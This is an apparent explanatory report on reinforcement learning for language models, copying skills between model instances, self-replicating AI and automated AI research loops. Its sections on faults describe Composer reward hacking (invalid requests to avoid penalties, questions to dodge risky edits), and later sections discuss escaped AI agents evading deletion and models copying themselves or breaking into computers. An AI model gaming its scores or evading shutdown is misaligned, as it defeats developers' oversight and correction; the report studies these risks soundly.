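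The noise measure predicts the critical batch size only to within about a factor of ten. *Critical Batch Size Revisited* (2025) criticises the measure for relying on strong assumptions and proposes measuring the critical batch size directly, with a small amount of extra training. The original experiments also predate reinforcement learning on long written reasoning, where an update may have to wait minutes or hours for attempts to finish. Developers can reduce the wait by letting the model start new attempts before the latest update is ready. In Khatri and colleagues' experiments, this worked best when the model was at most eight updates behind.

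### Returns to more training

Khatri and colleagues spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours studying how language models improve with more reinforcement learning. (A GPU is a processor used for AI, and a GPU-hour is one of them running for an hour.) They found that a model's success rate on new problems of the same kind follows an S-shaped curve. If *x* is the computing used so far, then

success rate = start + (ceiling − start) / (1 + (*m*/*x*)ˢ)

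where *m* is the amount of computing that achieves half the possible gain, and *s* sets how steep the curve is. Suppose a model starts at 20%, its ceiling is 60%, *m* is 10,000 GPU-hours and *s* is 2, which is close to the value for their best method.

| GPU-hours | Success rate |
|---|---|
| 10,000 | 40% |
| 20,000 | 52% |
| 40,000 | 57.6% |
| 80,000 | 59.4% |

The first doubling adds 12 points, the second less than 6 and the third less than 2.

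The curve predicts real training runs well. Khatri and colleagues fitted it to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of a run with an 8-billion-parameter model, and the next 50,000 followed the prediction closely. Their method, ScaleRL, had a ceiling of 61%, plus or minus about two points, on their mathematics problems.

The curve assumes a fixed model and a fixed set of training problems, so its ceiling isn't a fixed limit on what trial and error can achieve. In one test, calculating the model's final outputs with more precise arithmetic raised the ceiling from 52% to 61%. Letting the model write longer answers slowed its early progress but also raised the ceiling. A larger model surpassed the 8-billion-parameter model's final performance with a sixth of the reinforcement learning. But making more attempts at fewer problems, with the total number of attempts per update fixed, had almost no effect.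 *IsoCompute Playbook* (2026) examines how best to use computing power for attempts.

### How much a score can teach

In *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025), the philosopher Toby Ord argues that reinforcement learning uses computing power inefficiently. A model that learns by predicting text can compare its prediction with the real text at every token, while one that receives only a pass or a fail learns at most one *bit*, the information in a fair coin toss, from each attempt, however long. Ord estimates that switching from predicting text to reinforcement learning cuts the information available per hour of training by a factor of 1,000 to 1,000,000.

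The expected information from a pass-or-fail score, in bits, is

−*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*)

A pass-or-fail result provides an average of 1 bit of information when the model passes half the time, 0.81 bits when it passes a quarter of the time and 0.08 bits when it passes 1% of the time. An agent that writes a million tokens in each attempt at a task it passes 1% of the time therefore gets, on average, less than a tenth of a bit per attempt.

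In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, Ord also used benchmark results for OpenAI's reasoning models to compare the gains from more reinforcement learning with those from more computing per answer. Matching the gain from 100 times as much computing per answer typically took 10,000 times as much reinforcement learning. A forum version, *How well does RL scale?*, extends the estimate to the jumps between early GPT models, each of which involved about 100 times as much training on text. Two earlier estimates found that matching one of these jumps takes about 1,000 times as much computing per answer. Since reinforcement learning seems to need twice as many tenfold increases, Ord concludes that it would take about a million times as much reinforcement learning to match one jump.

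Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) replies that there is little data on reinforcement learning, and that the cost of reaching a given level of ability falls fast. The millionfold figure is especially uncertain because it combines several rough estimates, including a trend based on only two models, o1 and o3.

The information argument also doesn't fully explain poor returns. If every attempt carried a ten-thousandth as much information as the same amount of text, reaching any given level of skill would cost 10,000 times as much, but a tenfold increase in spending would still bring the same improvement as before. Returns get worse only if the information per unit of computing keeps falling during training. That could happen as attempts get longer, or as the remaining problems become too easy or too hard. Some information is also more useful than other information,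 so learning that a proof strategy works may help more than learning which synonym a writer chose, even if both carry the same number of bits.

Even so, the problem Ord raises is serious for tasks that take an AI system days, because they give only one score at the end unless developers can find checkers that also score the intermediate steps.

### New abilities or more reliable old ones

Researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning gives language models new abilities or makes them better at using abilities they already have. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) take the second view in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, which is also the source of the experiments with six training methods mentioned earlier. They trained Qwen2.5-7B, a base model, on 2,000 competition mathematics problems and tested it during training. The table shows the percentage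 of problems it solved with one attempt and with 256.

| Updates | Training problems, 1 attempt | Training problems, 256 attempts | New problems, 1 attempt | New problems, 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9 | 67.2 | 10.2 | 69.1 |
| 150 | 26.1 | 66.3 | 25.1 | 68.3 |
| 300 | 33.6 | 65.3 | 27.1 | 66.6 |
| 450 | 42.5 | 64.3 | 28.3 | 63.9 |

Training made single attempts much more reliable, but the share of problems solved at least once in 256 attempts slowly fell. In another comparison, a base model solved 23 of the 30 problems in a 2024 competition at least once, while its trained version solved 19, all of which the base model had also solved. On a sample of programming problems, the trained model solved one that the original couldn't, but failed to solve four that the original had solved.

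Lucky guesses don't seem to explain the base models' success. Yue and colleagues read a base model's solutions to 25 school-level problems that it had rarely solved. For 24 of the problems, at least one solution had valid reasoning. They also found that a model could solve more problems after *distillation*, or training on solutions written by a stronger model. They think reinforcement learning stays within the base model's limits because the model can learn only from attempts it already makes.

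They contrast this with Go, where systems such as AlphaGo Zero started from random play and kept improving. Possible texts vastly outnumber possible moves in Go, and random text almost never solves a problem. A language model therefore has to rely on what it learned from human writing, which makes its attempts sensible but also keeps them close to what it has already learned.

The main reply is that Yue and colleagues' training was too short. Khatri and colleagues describe ProRL, a project that trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model for about 2,000 updates on a mix of reasoning tasks. Its developers reported that the trained model used solution strategies beyond those of the base model. But longer training isn't enough by itself, since coverage in the table falls with every additional 150 updates. ProRL also used several techniques to keep training stable and the model's outputs varied.

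Another reply is that total coverage hides new abilities. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) tracked individual problems and found that the trained model could solve some that the base model had failed in all 256 attempts. As training continued, the model also became unable to solve a growing number of problems it had once been able to solve, which offset the gains. Restricting updates to the hardest problems, those with no successes in eight attempts, raised coverage on difficult benchmarks above the base model's. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) likewise argues that well-chosen training problems can extend a model's abilities beyond those it started with.

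*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) suggests how this could happen. Training improves small steps that the model can already do, and the model then combines them into solutions it could almost never complete before. Suppose a problem takes 20 steps and the model gets each one right half the time. It would solve the whole problem about once in a million attempts, so the base model would almost certainly fail all 256. If training on shorter problems raises each step's success rate to 90%, the model solves the long problem 12% of the time. Training has only made each step more reliable, but in practice the model has a new ability.

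*What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) found smaller effects. It examined 29 school-level problems that a small model got wrong before training and right afterwards. Before training, the model could already solve all 29 within 64 attempts. In a longer run, 2,000 further updates raised accuracy from 30% to 41% even when the scoring ignored formatting, which the researchers call a modest but genuine gain in reasoning. More of the total improvement came from learning to present answers in the required format.

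Researchers have also studied the models' internal workings, with conflicting results. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* found 13 internal features linked to reasoning that were inactive early in training and clearly active by the end. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) found that training changed which outputs a model was most likely to produce, but not how it internally represented arithmetic errors. Both findings could be right, because the papers measured different things and a feature that only becomes active during training may still combine older ones.

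A survey, *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), concludes that the outcome of training depends on how close the base model is to solving the task. Most of these results fit that conclusion. If the model often succeeds, training makes it more reliable. If it succeeds only rarely, or can do only parts of the task, training may produce new abilities. If none of its attempts passes, it has nothing to learn from. Most of the evidence comes from small open models working on mathematics, so we can infer little from it about how far the leading developers have got with much longer training.

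Greater reliability is already valuable, because a model that succeeds on its first attempt needs no checker to pick out the correct attempt from several. But a system can keep improving for long only if its new successes help it solve problems that were previously too hard.

### Transfer to tasks outside training

Game-playing systems transfer little skill from one game to another. AlphaZero's developers could reuse the training method for chess, shogi and Go, but they had to train a separate network for each game. Language models start with broad knowledge, so training on one task is more likely to help with others.

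In Yue and colleagues' experiments, the first 150 updates helped almost as much on similar new problems as on the training problems. The next 300 added 16.4 points on the training problems but only 3.2 on new ones, which suggests that the model was increasingly learning those particular problems. On MATH500, a separate and easier set of competition problems, single-attempt accuracy rose from 34.5% to 74.4% in the first 150 updates, then only to 76.3%. Part of the early gain may come from better formatting, because untrained models often present their answers badly.

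*Select and Improve* (2026) tested transfer under more controlled conditions. The researchers first taught models to solve artificial problems of two to five steps by reasoning forwards, backwards or both ways, and then trained them with reinforcement learning. Models taught one strategy learned to apply it to problems of six to nine steps, but they hardly improved on problems that called for the other strategy, so their overall accuracy levelled off at about 50% to 60%. The model taught both did better by learning when to use each.

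All of these tests involve mathematics, where answers are easy to check. They can't show whether training on checkable work improves a model's legal advice or its judgement about a school reform, and Karnofsky's version of the argument depends on that kind of transfer.

Even within mathematics, how well skills transfer to new problems depends on how developers train the model. As Khatri and colleagues' models improved on problems like those in training, they generally also improved on a separate high-school competition. But with small batches, scores on outside benchmarks stopped improving early, while scores on problems like those in training kept rising. Larger batches, longer answers and larger models all seemed to help skills transfer.

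## Copying what one instance has learned

Once training has given one model a skill, a developer can copy its weights exactly to other instances. Those instances then have the same skill and the same faults without repeating the trial and error.

Copying takes little time even for a very large model. Composer 2, a programming model from the software company Cursor, has 1.04 trillion weights. According to the newsletter Machine Learning at Scale, Cursor uses ordinary cloud storage to send new weights to a separate company that runs the model. If each weight takes up one byte, the file is about one terabyte, and a connection of 10 gigabits per second can transfer it in about 14 minutes.

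### When copying pays

People have to learn a skill individually, even when they share a teacher. Suppose training a model in some skill costs *F*, teaching it to one person costs *h*, and *N* workers need it. Leaving aside wages and the cost of running the model, training the model is cheaper when

*N* > *F*/*h*

Copying helps most with skills that many workers need in the same form. If training a model costs $1 million and teaching a person costs $2,000, the model is cheaper when more than 500 workers need the skill. For a million workers, training the model costs $1 per worker. A laboratory with five workers could teach them all for $10,000, a hundredth of the cost of training the model.

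### A million days of experience per day

Copies can also gather experience in parallel and pool it. In 2023 the machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt estimated how much a language model of 2030 could learn this way. He started from the number of copies that its developer could run:

1. People think at about 380 words a minute, or roughly 500 tokens.
2. The computing that trained GPT-3 could instead have produced about 900 billion tokens. At 500 tokens a minute, that is about 3,400 years of thinking.
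3. Steinhardt projected that the computing used to train a leading model would grow 33,000-fold by 2030. Larger models also cost more to run, so he expected the number of tokens that this computing could produce to grow only by the square root, or about 180 times. He added a factor of four because GPT-3 was larger than ideal for its training budget. This gives about 2.5 million years.
4. He lowered the figure to 1.8 million years because developers might run short of training text, with a likely range of 0.4 to 10 million.
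5. If training takes 1.2 years, the same hardware can run 1.5 million copies at human speed.

Steinhardt rounded this down to a million copies. If each gains a day of experience every day, together they gain a million days, which he put at roughly 2,500 years.

He reached a similar number by looking at demand for chatbots. ChatGPT had about 13 million users a day in January 2023, but he guessed that it wrote only about as much for them each day as 50,000 people could think. With twenty times as many users, it would write as much as a million people could think in a day.

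The estimate depends on several assumptions besides the growth in computing:

- The developer has enough work or practice tasks to keep a million copies busy.
- A copy learns as much from a day of producing text as a person learns from a day of experience.
- Training can combine the experience of all the copies without wasting much of it.

For the third assumption, Steinhardt relied on work by McCandlish and colleagues, which predicts that little is wasted below the critical batch size, and noted that developers routinely use batches in the millions. The second assumption is the weakest, because a copy that answers questions all day learns only from the feedback it gets, however much text it produces. If each copy receives 100 pass-or-fail results a day, a million copies receive at most 100 million bits, or 12.5 megabytes.

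A reader of Steinhardt's forecast objected that people also choose what to learn. They look for gaps in their knowledge, follow a subject for years and connect what they find. A chatbot gets whatever questions its users ask, and users tend to ask questions they expect it to answer well.

### Learning that must happen in order

A million people who each study a subject for one day learn less together than one person who studies it for 2,500 years, because some lessons depend on earlier ones. They would all learn the beginning of the subject, and nobody would reach the advanced parts.

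A simple formula shows how much this matters. Suppose one learner needs 10,000 days to become an expert, and a share *s* of that learning must happen in order. If *N* copies can divide the rest perfectly, the time they need is

10,000 × (*s* + (1 − *s*)/*N*) days

A million copies can finish the learning that can be split among them in almost no time, but learning that must happen in order takes them as long as it would take one copy. If one copy would need 10,000 days in total and 5% of the learning must happen in order, a million copies still need 500 days, so they learn only 20 times as fast as one.

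Running the copies faster would shorten the time needed for learning that must happen in order. Steinhardt calculated that a developer could replace *k*³ copies with a single copy that runs *k*² times as fast. With *k* = 5, a million copies at human speed become 8,000 copies at 25 times human speed. The 8,000 copies together do only a fifth as much thinking in the same time, but each finishes a long series of lessons that build on each other much sooner.

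| Share that must happen in order | One learner | A million copies at human speed | 8,000 copies at 25 times human speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10,000 days | 14 minutes | 72 minutes |
| 1% | 10,000 days | 100 days | 4 days |
| 5% | 10,000 days | 500 days | 20 days |
| 20% | 10,000 days | 2,000 days | 80 days |

This only works if the learner spends its time thinking, because a faster copy still has to wait just as long for a customer's reply or a laboratory result.

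Nobody knows how large the share is for most skills. In one thought experiment, ten copies of a model that works like an eight-year-old's brain each spend an hour on a different activity. One reads about trucks, another watches a baking programme and a third builds a virtual sandcastle. The question is whether a developer could then combine everything they learned into one model that is as good as one that had done all ten activities in turn.

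No animal can do this, but animals can't split and merge their brains, so we can infer little from them about what software can do. The three lessons also don't depend on one another, so they are easier to combine. Mathematics is harder to divide up, because a pupil has to understand multiplication before exponentiation. Copies could still help if they shared what they had learned after each stage and then split up again.

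By playing games in parallel, AlphaZero fit more than five years of chess into nine hours, about 5,000 times faster than playing them one after another. But chess games are short and always produce a clear result, so AI systems learning to do the work of a lawyer or a biologist may not get the same speed-up.

### Routes for sharing experience

*Continual learning* is learning that continues as a system works through new tasks. *Continual Learning Exam* (2026) defines it for AI agents as using experience and feedback to update the model's weights, the information stored outside them, or both. Developers can pass this learning between instances in several ways.

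Cursor pools experience from its users to update one shared set of weights. As Jackson, Trapani and colleagues explain in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, the company collects billions of tokens from users' sessions with the current model and turns users' reactions into scores. It then calculates changes to all the weights, tests the new version and releases it if the results are good. The cycle takes about five hours.

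In a comparison involving users of Composer 1.5, the updated model's edits stayed in the users' code 2.28% more often. Users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied replies, and the model responded 10.3% faster. The gains are modest and the figures are the company's own, but they come from real work rather than a benchmark.

The five-hour cycle also shows how having to make updates one after another limits pooled learning. The hypothetical task described earlier needed at least 10,000 updates, however many examples each one used. At one update per cycle, it would take nearly six years. Cursor can get more from each cycle by collecting more sessions, but only up to a point.

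Other companies retrain a separate version of a model for each customer. Inc. Russia reports that the start-up Trajectory lets customers connect an open model to their own software, collect data on how well the model works and retrain it automatically. Its customers include Harvey, which uses the service to teach models about contracts. What one customer's version learns helps every instance of it, but other customers don't benefit unless somebody shares the data or the weights.

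Distillation, or training one model on another's outputs, works between models of different sizes or designs, where copying the weights would not. It is less exact than copying, because the second model learns only what those outputs show.

Developers can also merge models by combining their weights. The simplest way is to average them, but changes can cancel out. Suppose one copy learns a skill by raising a weight by 0.2, and another learns a different skill by lowering the same weight by 0.2. Averaging returns the weight to its original value, and both skills may suffer. Pooling updates often reduces this problem, because the copies' weights never move far apart.

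A newer idea is to edit a model's weights directly. The Rio Times' *Preprint Says AI Model Rewrote Own Weights* (2026) describes an experiment in which GPT-6 Astra edited 0.016% of a small model's weights. The small model's score on 500 mathematics problems rose from 7.9% to 48.1%. It isn't clear whether such edits can pass on a skill that the small model doesn't already partly have.

The last route stores lessons as notes that any instance with access can read, without changing the weights. In *Learning on the Job* (2026), agents saved what they learned from the results of their work and from later corrections. With this memory, the model Mistral Large succeeded on its first try 2.6 times as often as with a fixed set of documents to consult. The method also solved 22 of 84 previously unsolved tasks.

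People can read notes and delete bad ones, which they can't easily do with changes to weights. But an agent has to find the right note and apply it correctly every time. *CLaaS* (Fallah, Naihin and colleagues, 2026) compared keeping experience in the model's prompt with training on it. Training helped more on later tasks and caused less forgetting, though the study tested only one adversarial task. The two approaches can also work together. *Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?* (2026) suggests that reinforcement learning can improve how agents use saved experience.

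### Whether models can learn on the job

In *What fully automated firms will look like*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argues that people focus too much on how clever a single AI system might be and too little on what many copies could do together. An automated company could copy its best engineer a million times, or copy a whole team that works well together. A central model could learn from everything the copies see, while a human chief executive has to rely on summaries. A successful company could even copy itself, which a company made up of people can't do.

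Patel is describing future systems that can do almost anything a person can, and he is only 25% confident that the picture is roughly right. He is much less optimistic about current systems. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel (2025) argues that models still learn poorly on the job.

Patel gives the example of a biologist who has to decide whether a dot on a slide is a macrophage, a type of immune cell. An AI researcher told her that it would be easy to train a model to do this. Patel replies that each laboratory prepares its slides differently, and that her job contains many other small tasks like it. In terms of the cost formula, *N* is tiny for each task, so separate training is never worthwhile, whereas a person can learn the task from a short explanation.

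Patel also sees evidence in AI companies' spending. They pay for training environments built to teach models to use web browsers and Excel, which would be pointless if models could soon learn such skills by themselves. One reply is that teaching a common skill once and copying it is cheaper than having every instance learn it. Patel accepts this for common tools but thinks most jobs depend heavily on knowledge specific to one company.

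Another reply is that companies only need to automate AI research, because a million copies of an AI researcher could then work out how to make models learn as people do. Patel finds it implausible that systems without a child's ability to learn would solve a problem that researchers have failed to solve for decades.

The two essays are compatible, because poor learning on the job limits what the copies have to share. In December 2025 Patel expected companies to release something they called continual learning within a year, but thought human-level learning on the job might take another 5 to 10 years. He doubted that the first company to make progress would gain a runaway lead, since its rivals would soon figure out its method.

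The evidence from 2026 mostly fits this forecast of gradual progress. Cursor's model learns from its users, but the company first has to collect huge amounts of data and build the scoring system, whereas a new employee can learn from one correction. The note-taking agents are more like the employee because they can use a single correction without any training. Their results suggest that Patel's problem may be easier to reduce than he implied, although 62 of the 84 previously unsolved tasks remained unsolved.

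Work on models that directly improve themselves is at an earlier stage. In the main experiment that The Rio Times describes, a model with 27 billion weights examined and edited its own weights. The best edit raised its accuracy on new mathematics problems from 57.2% to 63.8%. Each session began again from the original weights, so the gains didn't build on one another. The three smaller versions either made no edit or damaged themselves. By late November 2026, The Rio Times had found no independent replication.

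In 2026, most AI was still "trained once and then frozen", according to an announcement by the start-up Noeri that Jack Clark quotes in his newsletter. Noeri has an interest in saying so because it is working on continual learning, and Cursor's five-hour cycle is a clear exception.

### Faults spread with skills

Copying a model also copies its mistakes and vulnerabilities to attack, so a whole workforce of copies can fail at once. Suppose 1,000 people each have an independent 1% chance of falling for a certain trick. About ten will fall for it, and the chance that all of them do is practically zero. If 1,000 identical instances replace them, the average is still ten, but there is a 99% chance that the trick works on none and a 1% chance that it works on all.

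An attacker can test tricks on one copy and then use any that work on all the others. Using models from different developers gives only partial protection, because their mistakes overlap.

Pooled learning adds another danger because a fault that begins in training reaches every instance with the next update. Jackson and colleagues describe two such faults in Composer, both examples of reward hacking.

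The first involved requests to read a file or run a command. Cursor originally threw out sessions in which the model had made an invalid request, so the model learned to avoid a bad score by making an invalid request when it was likely to fail. Cursor fixed this by counting such sessions as failures.

In the second case, part of the score depended on the model's edits. The model learned to put off risky edits by asking the user questions, since it couldn't lose points for code it hadn't written. Without a correction, it would have edited code far less often, but Cursor noticed the change and adjusted the scoring.

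Corrections spread as quickly as faults, which is an advantage over people, who would each have to unlearn a bad habit. But the developer has to notice the fault first, and rare faults are especially hard to catch. If a fault appears once in 100,000 uses, a test with 10,000 uses has less than a 10% chance of revealing it. A million instances each doing one task a day would produce about ten of these failures every day.

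Copying the best model everywhere can also slow later progress, because trial and error needs variety. Evolutionary program search has the same problem when one program's descendants take over. Keeping several different models in use could preserve variety, as islands (populations that evolve separately) do in evolutionary search.

### Copying without a designer

In all these examples, people decide which models to copy, but AI systems that copied themselves could evolve without anyone making that choice. *Evolvable AI*, an April 2026 paper by Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, distinguishes two forms of evolution. In a "breeder" scenario, people set the goals and control reproduction, while in an "ecosystem" scenario, selection arises from the environment and the systems best at getting themselves copied become common.

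They warn that ecosystem selection reliably produces cheating, parasitism and deception, even in very simple systems. In an experiment called Tierra, for example, small programs copied themselves and competed for a computer's memory and processing time, and parasites evolved that nobody had designed. The programs were confined to an isolated environment, so they posed no danger to other computers.

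Imperfect control of escaped AI agents might make matters worse. Suppose each agent makes an average of 0.9 copies of itself before defenders delete it. The population then shrinks and dies out. But if one copy changes in a way that helps its descendants avoid deletion, and they average 1.1 copies each, their expected number grows more than a hundredfold in 50 generations. Müller and colleagues compare this to antibiotics, which kill most bacteria but leave the resistant ones to multiply.

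Exact copying alone can't cause this kind of evolution, because selection requires copies that differ in something they pass on, such as their stored instructions, the programs around the model, or weights they have trained further.

The philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich think AI's development so far looks more like the domestication of animals. In *The Selfish Machine*, they argue that people select AI systems for traits such as obedience, so competition between companies needn't produce selfish systems. They agree that advanced AI systems that "went feral" and reproduced without human supervision could be a grave danger.

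The two sides disagree about how close that is. Müller and colleagues consider the Darwin Gödel Machine a step towards an ecosystem. In this system, a language model rewrites programming agents, tests them and keeps the promising ones. Boudry replies in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* that people chose the programming tests that decide which agents survive. Boudry has the better case on this example, since the system is an evolutionary program search with a human-made checker.

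Open models are harder to classify, because anyone can copy and change them. Müller and colleagues see this as closer to ecology than to farming. Boudry compares it to medieval farming, when farmers bred many varieties of crops without a central plan. Some users may breed AI systems for harmful purposes, but he considers that human misuse rather than blind evolution.

Müller and colleagues also argue that domestication is less reassuring for AI than for cattle. Farmers select animals for milk or meat, while developers select AI systems for intelligence, which could help the systems escape control. Boudry answers that chess programs have improved for decades without becoming harder to control. The comparison is weak because a chess program can only choose moves, while many AI agents can run commands and copy files.

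In their *Reply to Boudry* (2026), Müller and colleagues add that breeders of complex AI systems can judge them only by their behaviour, so tests may miss rare but catastrophic failures. They also cite experiments in which AI systems copied themselves without being explicitly told to, or broke into other computers to make copies. They accept that this ability didn't come from evolution, but it removes one barrier to the ecosystem scenario.

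In *What Does AI Want?*, Boudry concedes that judging by behaviour carries some risk, but notes that animal breeders judged this way for thousands of years without understanding genetics. He thinks apparent deception by language models serves no interest of their own, because their survival doesn't depend on whether it succeeds.

Each side relies on premises that the other disputes. The ecosystem scenario requires AI systems to be able to keep copying themselves despite attempts to stop them. The copies must also pass on differences that affect their survival, over enough generations for selection to act. They don't need to be more intelligent than people or to want anything. Boudry's case for domestication requires people to keep control of copying and to recognise dangerous traits in time. *Getting Back to Nature*, a review of feral animals and plants, shows that the first condition can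 fail, because domesticated species sometimes return to living without people.

Boudry thinks AI systems will probably go feral at some point, but he doesn't think this would be the end of the world. He predicts a long contest like the one between computer viruses and antivirus software, with obedient AI systems helping the defenders. This requires the defenders to adapt about as quickly as the escaped systems do. Müller and colleagues consider the possible harm too great to wait for proof, while Boudry objects that excessive caution also does harm, for example when people lose the benefits of a new technology.

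Despite these differences, Boudry supports Müller and colleagues' proposal to ban the release of self-replicating agents. A narrower rule would need a way to tell when a system has become too evolvable. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, argue that regulators can't apply the distinction between breeders and ecosystems until researchers make it measurable.

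## Automated experiments in AI research

AI research also relies on trial and error. A researcher changes the code that trains a model, runs it, and keeps the change if the result is better. In an *automated research loop*, an AI agent repeats these steps without waiting for a person. If such loops work well enough, each generation of AI systems could help people build the next one sooner.

### The simplest loop

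Andrej Karpathy, one of OpenAI's founders, released a small example called autoresearch in 2026. It has three main files. One prepares the data and never changes. Another contains the whole training program for a small language model, and the agent may edit anything in it. The last contains the agent's instructions, which a person writes. The loop works like this:

1. The agent edits the training program.
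2. The program trains a model for five minutes.
3. A fixed test measures how well the model predicts new text.
4. If the score has improved, the agent keeps the edit. If not, it restores the previous version.
5. The agent tries another edit.

The score is in *bits per byte*, the average number of bits needed to encode each byte of the new text using the model's predictions, so lower is better. The fixed training time of five minutes allows a fair comparison between very different designs. A larger model, for instance, may learn more from each example but sees fewer examples in that time. Unlike evolutionary program search, this loop keeps only the current best program.

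Fortune (2026) reports that Karpathy let an agent run for two days, and it did 700 experiments and found 20 changes that improved training, or about one for every 35 experiments. Applying all 20 changes to a somewhat larger model sped up its training by 11%. This test matters because changes that help only a tiny model in a five-minute run have little practical use.

### How many trials fit into a night

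At five minutes each, one machine can run 12 trials an hour, or 96 in an eight-hour night, if the agent needs no time between them. (Only 576 such runs fit into 48 hours one after another, so some of Karpathy's 700 probably overlapped or ended early.)

With several agents working at once, the rate is

trials per hour = number of agents × efficiency / hours per trial

where an efficiency of 1 means that the agents never slow one another down. Ning, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Auto Research with Specialist Agents Develops Effective and Non-Trivial Training Recipes*, measured this on a task with ten-minute training runs. Including evaluation and waiting, one agent completed 2.26 trials an hour and ten agents completed 18.15, an efficiency of 80%. The agents lost time because they shared the same pool of GPUs. The table applies that efficiency to autoresearch as well.

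| Set-up | Trials per hour | Trials in eight hours |
|---|---|---|
| Autoresearch, one machine | 12 | 96 |
| Autoresearch, ten machines | 96 | 768 |
| Ning and colleagues, one agent | 2.26 | 18 |
| Ning and colleagues, ten agents | 18.15 | 145 |

Ten machines can test more ideas in a night than one, but they can still make at most 96 successive improvements, each building on the last.

### Better recipes for small models

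Ning and colleagues gave teams of agents three training programs to improve. Each agent specialised in one aspect, such as the model's design or the order of its training data, and all of them could read a shared record of earlier trials. No human chose, edited or repaired a trial during the search.

| Task | Start | Best result | Trials | Changes kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Train a language model that fits into 16 megabytes (bits per byte, lower is better) | 1.0810 | 1.0722 | 900 | 36 |
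| Train a small language model in a fixed time (benchmark score, higher is better) | 0.1618 | 0.2244 | 200 | 5 |
| Train an image classifier to 96% accuracy (seconds, lower is better) | 26.36 | 25.15 | 97 | 4 |

The improvements were 0.81%, 38.7% and 4.59%. These percentages are on different scales, but the quality of the starting programs probably also explains part of the difference. The 16-megabyte task started from a record that people had already worked hard to reach, while the second task started from a standard recipe. In the second task, one agent found and replaced a slow calculation method that was holding up training, and later agents used the time saved to train on more text.

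The agents kept the changes from 45 of the 1,197 trials. Another 592 ran correctly without improving the score, and the remaining 560 crashed or broke a rule, for example by producing a model that was too large.

Ning and colleagues also ran 600 control trials on the 16-megabyte task to find out which parts of the system mattered. After 200 trials, the ten specialists had improved the score by 0.73%, ten identical agents by 0.60% and a single agent by 0.52%. Without the record of earlier trials, the improvement was only 0.33%. Each version ran once, so chance may explain the smaller differences, but the record seems to have mattered more than the number of agents. The specialists' next 700 trials raised their improvement only from 0.73% to 0.81%.

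The agents mostly combined known techniques. Ning and colleagues note that the agents proposed nothing as new as the Transformer, the design today's language models are built on.

The same kind of loop can improve things other than training programs. In *AGENTIC-IMODELS*, Singh, Tan and colleagues (2026) had agents write statistical models that predict accurately and that a language model can understand from a printed description. The researchers showed the agents 43 tests of understanding during the search and hid another 157. One of the new models predicted almost as well as TabPFN, a strong existing method. A language model passed 71% of the hidden tests on the new model and 17% on TabPFN. Because the agents never saw these tests, memorised answers can't explain the result.

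### Longer campaigns on larger models

In *A-Evolve-Training*, Shi, He and colleagues (2026) at Amazon entered a system of AI agents in a competition to post-train a 30-billion-weight NVIDIA Nemotron model to solve logic puzzles. The system ran four rounds over several weeks. In each round, eight agents started from the same training program. One ran it unchanged to measure random variation, and the other seven each explored a different kind of change. Another agent then compared the results and rewrote the plan for the next round.

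| Round | Internal score | Competition score |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.79 | 0.80 |
| 1 | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| 2 | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| 3 | 0.93 | 0.85 |
| 4 | 0.89 | 0.86 |

On 1 June 2026, the best human entry scored 0.87, and the system ranked eighth of about 4,000 entries. It reached that rank in 32 agent sessions, far fewer than Karpathy's 700 experiments.

In round 3 the internal score rose sharply while the competition score hardly changed. The agents had found ways to do well on one type of puzzle in the internal test, but these didn't help in the competition. In round 4 the system stopped trying to maximise the internal score. The internal score fell and the competition score rose.

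Shi and colleagues had already written into the system's fixed rules that the competition score overrides the internal one and that the gap between them is a useful signal. The system applied these rules well when it changed strategy, which they call a discovery by the system, but it didn't have to work out for itself which score to trust. The competition score also guided the search, so it isn't an independent test of the final model. The result comes from a single campaign that nobody has repeated.

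ByteDance's *Athanor* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) has a stronger final test. It gave four copies of Claude Opus 5.5 a small base model, Qwen3-4B-Base, and asked them to raise the model's average score on six kinds of task. Each agent had eight GPUs and could read the others' results and use their models. They could train on public data but couldn't use a stronger model as a teacher. A second set of tests, which the agents didn't know existed, measured the same abilities with different questions.

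| Model | Tests the agents saw | Hidden tests |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 15.9 | 9.2 |
| Agents' model after 104 hours | 67.3 | 48.2 |
| Developer's own instruction-trained version | 66.5 | 47.9 |
| Developer's reasoning version | 80.5 | 63.0 |

The agents' model matched the developer's instruction-trained version, as the small differences in the table are within the margin of error. It was better at tasks that require a series of actions but clearly worse at logic and mathematics. It remained far behind the developer's reasoning version. Much of the public data came from stronger models, so the agents benefited from them indirectly even without a teacher.

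The Athanor agents noticed that some of their highest scores were partly luck, so they tested 23 of their best models again. For 19 models, the first score was higher than the average of the later scores. The average difference was 0.4 points, but real improvements may be no larger than that near the end of a search.

The campaign cost about $11,800, with steeply diminishing returns. The agents reached a score of about 60 after spending $2,400, and the last six points cost about $8,000 more. One reason may be a lack of variety. Within an hour, all four agents had chosen the same public dataset as their main source, and they soon dropped the few alternatives they tried. Copies of one model tend to repeat one another's ideas in research too.

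### Figures from the laboratories

The most advanced loops probably run inside AI companies, where outsiders can't examine them. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a shift from chatbots that supplied short pieces of code to agents that write and edit whole files. By the company's figures, its model Claude wrote over 80% of the code added to its projects in May 2026, and each engineer added about eight times as much code per day as in 2024. More code doesn't necessarily mean more progress, because the agents may write longer programs or work on less important ones.

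Anthropic also reports that its models have improved at a task in which they speed up training code. The speed-up rose from about 3 times in May 2025 to about 52 times in April 2026. This is a large improvement on one task, but the size of a speed-up also depends on how slow the original code was.

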